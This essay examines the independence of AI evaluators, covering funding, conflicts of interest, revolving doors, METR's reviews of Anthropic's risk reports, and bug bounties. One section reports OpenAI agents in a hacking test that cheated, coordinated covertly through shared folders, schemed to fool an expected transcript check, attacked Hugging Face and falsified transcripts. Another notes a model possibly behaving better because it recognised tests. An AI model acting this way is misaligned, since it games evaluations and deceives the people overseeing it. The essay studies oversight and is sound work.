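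Working unpaid doesn't guarantee an evaluator editorial control either. METR was not paid for its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) discloses this at the top of the published version.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the donations that METR refuses. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees provided 6%. The donations came without restrictions, none of the revenue came from the companies themselves, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Still, Transluce could lose about a third of its income by offending Anthropic's employees. Their donations could even push it to judge OpenAI more harshly, since Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival. Readers can take these donations into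 account only because Transluce publishes the figures.

Apollo Research generally asks companies for a fair market rate for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. However, it also offers a commercial monitoring product called Watcher, and it worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's training against scheming before it began to assess OpenAI as an embedded evaluator. It may therefore judge methods that it has worked on.

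Goodfire, a start-up with Anthropic among its backers, contrasts most sharply with METR. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. In November, Goodfire became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

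Someone who owned 1% of Goodfire would have made about $50 million from a sale at that price. Rules about evaluation fees don't address such a stake. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to sell, so a company that wanted its expertise would have to hire its researchers one at a time, and those who stayed could keep publishing. OpenAI has also been in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. With each such purchase, some people who had worked outside the buyer would become its employees.

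Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it for evaluation, and in December 2025 the two companies also announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff for the partnership, which is probably worth much more to it than the evaluation fee. Similarly, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing in the year before it collapsed. Congress afterwards banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

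Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with about $10 million. AI companies can't cut these budgets, but the governments that set them often want things from those companies. In 2025, while its institute was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the British government signed agreements with both companies to explore using their products in public services.

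### The same few people

Expertise and independence are hard to combine partly because evaluators have to look for both in the same small group of people. Only a few companies train frontier models, so working at one of them is the best way to learn how such models go wrong. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, and hope that a market for licensed evaluators will draw it out of them. Until that happens, an evaluator that hires experienced staff will often hire people who have former colleagues at the companies it assesses, and perhaps shares in them.

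Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR split off, and became head of AI safety at the American government institute in 2024. By September 2026 he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Less prominent people also move between AI companies, evaluators and government. Transluce has recruited scientists from Google DeepMind, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, once led the American government centre. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata is a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. SecureBio is a partial exception because it mainly needs biologists, who are less likely to have worked at an AI company.

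The organisations are also tiny. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and its website names 27 technical staff. Gyges is too pessimistic in doubting that more than a small fraction of the employees work directly on evaluations, but the concern about scale is reasonable. Gyges argues that they could not even record what Anthropic, with its thousands of staff, is doing. The six people now at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's workforce, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI too. The FAA's Boeing office missed a great deal despite being slightly larger than METR.

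Strict rules about past employment would make these teams even smaller. Suppose a ban on former company staff raised the embedded evaluator's reporting rate in the simple model from 0.80 to 0.90, but removed enough skill from the team to lower detection from 0.70 to 0.60. Quality would fall from 0.56 to 0.54. With different numbers the ban could raise quality, so the case for it depends on how much of the team's skill came from the people it would exclude.

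### Should safety staff hold shares?

AI companies pay their staff, including the people who judge whether a model is safe, partly in shares. An internal evaluator whose finding delays a release may lose a large sum. Critics have asked why evaluators accept shares, and several Anthropic employees have defended doing so.

The weakest defence offered by evaluators who hold shares in the company is that they never think about the share price when they argue for a costly precaution. In experiments on conflicts of interest, people badly underestimated their own bias.

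Friends, colleagues and a prestigious job plausibly distort judgement more than shares do. Moore and colleagues found bias even in agents on a fixed fee, which fits this view. But if staff already face strong social pressure that nobody can remove, that seems a reason to remove the financial pressure.

Some employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, encouraged by Anthropic's offer to match such gifts. Anthropic matches three to one on up to half of a relatively early employee's equity, and one to one on up to a quarter of a later employee's. A pledge removes the personal gain, but the donor still has a reason to want the shares to rise, because the charity will then receive more. If the charity is an AI evaluator, it also gains when the shares rise, which makes METR's ban on donations from company employees seem more reasonable.

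Refusing shares is also a large pay cut. If only safety staff were expected to take one, some good researchers would choose to make models more capable instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety evaluators the same amount in cash. Shares may still have one advantage over cash, because colleagues may listen more to someone who stands to lose money by urging caution. But outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, so they would gain more from an evaluator with no shares. Paying cash to the few people who write or approve risk assessments seems a cheap improvement, though they would still have careers to protect.

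### Too close to the companies, or too much alike

Gyges's main charge is that METR is too friendly with Anthropic. Professional rules would generally treat accountants as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably fail a comparable test. Gyges also traces financial links between the two organisations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has major donors who invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the centre that METR came from. METR has since received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

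Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND tacitly understood that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. The funding chain is also too long to tell us much about METR's incentives today. The friendships bear more directly on METR's work, and METR does not deny them. It commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Gyges proposes that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts. The review would show whether the people with close ties also write about Anthropic.

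Critics also object that evaluators share an outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long prioritized catastrophic risks from AI. The article also notes that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that company employees are well suited to evaluating models.

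These charges imply different mistakes. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would make an evaluator lenient towards Anthropic, while a shared belief that AI may be catastrophic would, if anything, make an evaluator too quick to find danger. Both charges could be true of the same person, who might exaggerate the risk from AI in general but trust friends at one company to manage it.

A shared outlook also affects what evaluators look for. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of "industry and ideological capture". They argue that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks at frontier companies and neglect systems in everyday use, such as a model that screens job applicants. They belong to organisations that work on evaluation, so they may have an interest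 in a wider remit, but the concern is sound. In the simple model, a second team added much less when it shared the first team's blind spots. Evaluators can avoid favouring friends by staying away from their work, but making up for a shared outlook requires people with different concerns.

### Conflict rules and the revolving door

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and setting standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped design rules that would apply to them.

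In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. But OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

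Researchers have studied job offers more than other parts of this problem, though in other fields, and have found that the prospect of a better job can make an overseer tougher. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Enforcement tended to be more aggressive when the lawyers later left for private law firms, perhaps because they were showing future employers their skill, though there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) similarly found that credit-rating analysts who went on to investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities.

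The evidence is more troubling when evaluators review their future employer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts who left to work for a company they had rated inflated its ratings before moving. They found no sign that these analysts inflated other companies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

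None of these studies assigned jobs at random, and employers may hire people who already like them. But the results are consistent with each other if being skilled makes someone attractive to every employer, while doing a firm a favour makes them attractive only to that firm. AI evaluators are in the more worrying position, because the few companies they assess are also the most likely to offer them better-paid jobs. An AI company would also value an evaluator who finds serious flaws and reports them discreetly. The hope of a job could therefore lead evaluators to find more flaws but report them publicly less often.

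This favours a narrow cooling-off rule. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would remove most of the temptation and leave them free to work elsewhere. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee could start at METR immediately but not evaluate Anthropic's models for a while. A general ban on moving between industry and evaluation would keep knowledgeable people idle while their knowledge quickly went out of date.

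### Other ways to pay

Of the five sources of funding below, the main AI evaluators rely mostly on the first three.

| Source | Who uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company fees | Apollo Research, Accenture | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donations | METR, Transluce | Donors may have stakes in AI companies, and can stop giving |
| Government budgets | British and American institutes | Political priorities change |
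| Levy on AI companies | Bank and nuclear supervisors use similar fees | Someone has to set the rate and share out the money |
| Insurers | Little used so far | An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, mixes the first two. It promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial developers, and reports turning down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Disclosing the fees is better than hiding them, but readers still have to guess how much the fees influence its work.

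Insurers have a good reason to want accurate evaluations, but they probably can't be the first to pay for them. Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so evaluators have to earn that trust before insurers can sell much coverage. An insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

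A levy looks most promising for routine work. If AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, enough to fund five organisations of METR's size even at $500,000 per employee. But a levy would help little if each company could still choose its own evaluator, as the Gujarat plants did before the reform. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates.

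American lawmakers have so far done more to define independent evaluators than to fund them. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise and independence, but doesn't require any company to use a designated organisation. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to have a licensed evaluator assess them every six months.

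More money would not immediately produce more evaluators, because most of the people who could fill the new jobs now work for AI companies. Many would still own shares in their former employers and have friends who work there.

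## Company risk reports compared with outside reviews of the same evidence

METR has reasons to be lenient with Anthropic, because its staff have friends at AI companies and it needs continued access. The best way to check whether it is lenient is to compare what the two organisations wrote about the same models. In its published risk reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it judges its own models to be and why. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of these reports or of single sections, usually after seeing non-public material.

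### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. A reviewer who sees only the public text cannot tell whether the redacted passages would change the conclusion.

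Three of the reviews from 2026 combine agreement about the overall risk with substantial criticism.

| | March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | May: automated research, February report | November: automated research, August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Unredacted report and other internal material | Public report and some internal material | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |
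| Agreement | Risk of catastrophe very low but not negligible | Risk very low | Risk low |
| Disagreement | The model may have recognised Anthropic's tests | The report's evidence does not establish its conclusion | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
| New findings | Mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | One of Anthropic's own indicators implied that AI was speeding up research 1.97 times |

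In March, METR (2026) worried that Opus 4.6 had behaved better during Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended, because it recognised them as tests. These tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected that more remained undiscovered. Anthropic had let METR read the passages it cut from the public version, according to the full review (METR, 2026).

The May review by METR (2026) was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models could not automate research in any field, relying partly on a survey of staff who used them. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because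 of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR relied on hindsight in March too, when it wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers can't have this kind of evidence before a model is released, or when a company uses the model only internally. We can therefore learn little from METR's agreement in these two cases about how well a review would work when the company most needs one.

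METR published two versions of each review, one about the report it first received and one about the text as Anthropic planned to revise it, and it recommends the first. This is good practice, because someone who read only the corrected report and its review would see more agreement than there had been. However, although METR assessed the redactions in the 2025 pilot, it did not assess in May whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal test suites and monitoring data out of the public report.

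The remaining review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had the narrowest access. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

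According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic itself raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. It also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after admitting a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous material. So Anthropic publishes some unflattering facts about itself. But no reviewer could have learned of the gap from Anthropic's earlier documents, because Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote them.

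Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Language models tend to favour their own company's models when they grade answers, so this review is a weak substitute for an outsider's.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's most thorough work at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, they could improve faster than outsiders can assess them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the speed-up from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the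 Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also had employee surveys and test results for unreleased models.

METR got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models. One useful piece of data was the date each model became available to most employees. If a company's staff start using a model in March and the public gets it in July, someone who tracks only public launches will date the advance four months late and will miss any model the company never releases.

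To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

- In the main analysis, scores had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.
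- Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR gives two possible explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The choice of method matters more than the confidence interval suggests, because an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment took this view, which suggests that some did not.

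METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the earlier pace and other causes 0.2 times. If the pace is really only 1.4 times what it was, AI would have added about 0.3 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, though it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw "signs of life".

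All of these figures come from well-specified tasks, which are easy to score because they have clear answers. METR does not know how closely progress on these tasks tracks usefulness in messier work. Anthropic's models also do so well on many of its benchmarks that little room remains to measure improvement.

One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic's own interest in the result is harder to determine. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. A high estimate could please investors and alarm regulators, so readers can't correct for Anthropic's influence by adjusting the estimate in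 one direction.

### Public and private wording

Anthropic had already answered the same question publicly in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

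The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. Anthropic told readers of the private version that it could not determine whether the figure was above or below 2, but told the public only that it was below. Someone who wanted the figure to be below 2 could have chosen the public wording sincerely, much as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments believed their own valuations.

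METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These two judgements are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But the warning is of little use if the company waits for clear proof that its models have crossed the threshold.

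Anthropic also sets the threshold, revises it, and makes the first judgement about whether its models have met it. According to its August report, it had updated the threshold for automating AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons for such a change, especially when its tests have become too easy for its models. But METR can only disagree after Anthropic has made its judgement, and METR's review came out nearly four months after 15 July. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

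### What Anthropic redacted

According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but could not describe. Anthropic had redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much its methods had improved, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's concern that publication could speed up other developers is a stronger reason for redaction here than in most safety reviews, because developers could use evidence about what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. Publishing it could therefore worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a given redaction for safety or for commercial advantage, since either motive would lead it to remove the same paragraph.

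Readers can see how much the main estimate depends on METR's choice of method and decide how far to rely on it. They have less information for judging what METR found about the future. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for a government deciding how quickly to act, but Anthropic withheld the details about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the lack of bottlenecks as one of the report's central conclusions and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. Anyone who wanted to dispute that extrapolation would also need the withheld details.

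Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An equally honest team could have read the same evidence and arrived at a different number, and readers have no second opinion to compare with METR's.

Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then. Anyone verifying a promise to slow down would want to know that division. METR told readers that the check had been dropped and said it regretted that the redactions forced the public to rely so heavily on its judgement. It also noted that such criticism could reduce its access to companies in future. This counts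 against the view that METR puts keeping its access above everything else.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August 2026 about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from the safety group Redwood Research produced the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

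The incident began on 8 July with a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software weakness to capture a flag, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same store, and some noticed traces of the others there. They began leaving messages by creating folders there.

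The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these flags, because they believed the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got a flag the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the check they expected, and their attempts to learn how the scoring worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

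The investigators mainly contributed detail on how the agents reasoned and cooperated. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcript by making it look as if they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it is still worrying for anyone who reviews an AI company, because transcripts are often the best evidence of what a model did.

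OpenAI had already made the message board public on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). Its own report covered a longer period, from before the attack to the days that followed, and drew partly on the work of the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The two reports therefore can't clearly show what the reviewers found that OpenAI would have missed.

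OpenAI also limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems, and its plans for fixing the problem. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. The investigators' questions covered what the agents did and why, but not why nobody at the company had noticed.

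Spending time on site helped the outsiders in ways that a single delivery of documents would not have. They had planned one two-day visit. When they raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back to resolve them. When they complained in their second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project. An investigator with the same files but no one to ask might have misunderstood what happened.

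The investigators also admit in the report that, while drafting it, they knew harsh findings might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. In the condition V > p × A, their A included access to incidents at every AI company, so they had a reason for restraint even if they never expected to work with OpenAI again.

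### The case for publishing evidence

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued for publishing evidence a month later. Cotra thinks it is premature to ask outsiders to "verify" AI companies' safety claims, because no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Even good scores on alignment tests may show only that a model has learned to game the tests. Cotra would therefore prefer that evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing it. Readers would then have to trust only that the evaluators weren't lying.

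According to Cotra, AI companies need published evidence too, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally awkward for competitors, and attempts to arrange it have run into difficulty. Researchers learn about rival companies' safety methods mainly from what those companies publish, which is seldom detailed enough to copy. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards if they had the evidence. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do.

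The main objection to this is commercial. It is strongest for evidence about how to build more capable models, which is what Anthropic redacted in November, and weaker for evidence about accidents. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let the Hugging Face investigators quote no more than thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Raw reasoning may give rivals clues about how OpenAI trains its models, but a hundred short extracts would probably not reveal much more than thirty.

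Publishing a full description of how agents falsified their transcripts also poses a security risk, because it could teach other people, or later models, to do the same. Keeping the details between the company and its evaluator reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because evaluators can be attacked too. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

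A second evaluator could help when evidence must stay secret. Anthropic could show the redacted material to another organisation, which would write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. Readers would have more reason to rely on the estimates if they were close, such as 1.9 and 2.1. A wide gap, such as 1.2 and 2.8, would show how much depended on who interpreted the evidence. The public would learn this without seeing anything that could help a competitor. Redactions could also expire, since details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will be much less useful to rivals in 2028.

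### What agreement proves

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in the pilot review and in all three reviews in the table. METR may have been lenient with Anthropic, or the risk may really have been low, in which case a completely independent reviewer would have agreed too. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. The criticisms are more informative, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that the company's evidence was inadequate or that its models might have crossed a warning threshold.

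A reviewer's agreement with a risk report is also weaker evidence that the report is right when the company supplied the facts. Suppose that 20 out of 100 reports reach the wrong conclusion, 10 because of bad reasoning and 10 because the company left out an important fact (these numbers are invented). A reviewer who works only from the reports might catch 8 of the first group and none of the second. They would then endorse 92 reports, 12 (13%) of them wrong. If they also gathered their own evidence and caught 5 of the second group, they would endorse 87 reports, 7 (8%) of them wrong.

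Much of METR's work falls between these two cases. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. That many scores would make a crude deception difficult, but METR still had to assume that Anthropic had measured them properly and hadn't left out any that pointed to a different conclusion.

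A company acting in good faith can still give outside reviewers the wrong facts. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A reviewer who had checked only the July material might have wrongly confirmed that there were three incidents. METR's request improved the evidence before METR had read any of it, probably because people look at material again when they prepare it for someone else.

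A reviewer can depend less on the company's good faith by choosing which records to see. If METR picked 200 of Anthropic's internal test runs at random and asked for the full transcripts, a refusal or a gap would itself be informative. Someone other than the company's management could also choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

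Testing the company's systems directly avoids much of the problem, because the results do not depend on how the company describes those systems. An outsider placed inside Anthropic in early 2026 found weaknesses that its staff had missed.

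## What bug bounties and public contests have found

Companies can also have outsiders attack their systems without bringing them into the company. In a bug bounty, a company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. It decides which systems people may attack, what counts as a flaw, how much to pay, and when the finder may discuss the flaw publicly. Public contests work much the same way but have a closing date and a prize fund.

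Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its bounty on ordinary security flaws is typical. A finder must send a working demonstration and enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the flaw. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one reward. Finders must keep a flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it. The policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation, though it refers finders to the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. Bounty hunters therefore have a strong reason to report flaws to the company but much less freedom to disclose them publicly.

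Each bounty hunter usually knows little about the system, so the company relies on having many of them. If 100 people each had an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw (an invented figure), there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them found it. But adding more people doesn't help find a flaw that nobody can see from outside.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same browsers

Employees and bounty hunters look for bugs in the same web browsers, so their results can be compared fairly directly. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined about three years of bounties on Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox.

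| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Average cost per day | $485 | $658 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from bounties | 28% | 24% |

About three quarters of the patched flaws therefore came from elsewhere, including the companies' own staff. But either bounty program cost only about as much as employing one developer on a browser security team. Finifter and colleagues put that cost at about $500 a day, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Google paid for 371 flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263.

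This comparison leaves out the wages of the employees who read and check the reports. It also leaves out most of the hunters' labour, because hunters earn nothing for time in which they find no flaws. The typical recipient had received only one reward, and few could have lived on what they earned. If a company had to pay for all the hours hunters work, its own staff might be cheaper.

Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to the browsers' different architectures. The number of serious flaws outsiders find therefore depends on the product as well as their skill. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google mostly paid $500 or $1,000 but offered up to $10,000 for the most serious flaws. Google received more than two and a half times as many reports for nearly the same total cost.

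Browsers are probably a favourable case for outsiders. Most of the code in Chrome and Firefox is open source, so a bounty hunter could read much of what an employee could read. People who attack a commercial AI model through its public product have no comparable access. Finifter and colleagues warned that the balance of costs and benefits might differ for other kinds of software.

### Why newcomers matter

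Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of their regular bounty hunters. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason not to rely too much on such hires. It studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne and estimated that twice as many participants would find about 2.1 times as many flaws.

Individual hunters, however, soon ran out of finds. If k is the number of flaws a person has found in one programme, the chance of reaching k fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while total rewards grew in proportion to k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

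k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

By the tenth flaw in a programme, the expected payoff was about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff kept rising slowly, so hunters did better by switching programmes. Discoveries also declined as a programme aged, on average in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would receive about a third as many reports in its sixteenth week as in its first.

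Maillart and colleagues think each bounty hunter has particular skills and habits of mind, and so finds some flaws and then few others. They criticise Uber for using its bounty to find people to hire, because hunters who want a job may behave differently and the rest may lose interest. They recommend recruiting new hunters over retaining successful ones, and drawing attention to major software updates, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards.

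The data do not include the hours people worked. Hunters may therefore have stopped finding flaws because a newer programme looked more profitable, rather than because they had run out of ideas. Programmes with many easy flaws may also attract more participants, which would exaggerate the benefit of recruiting.

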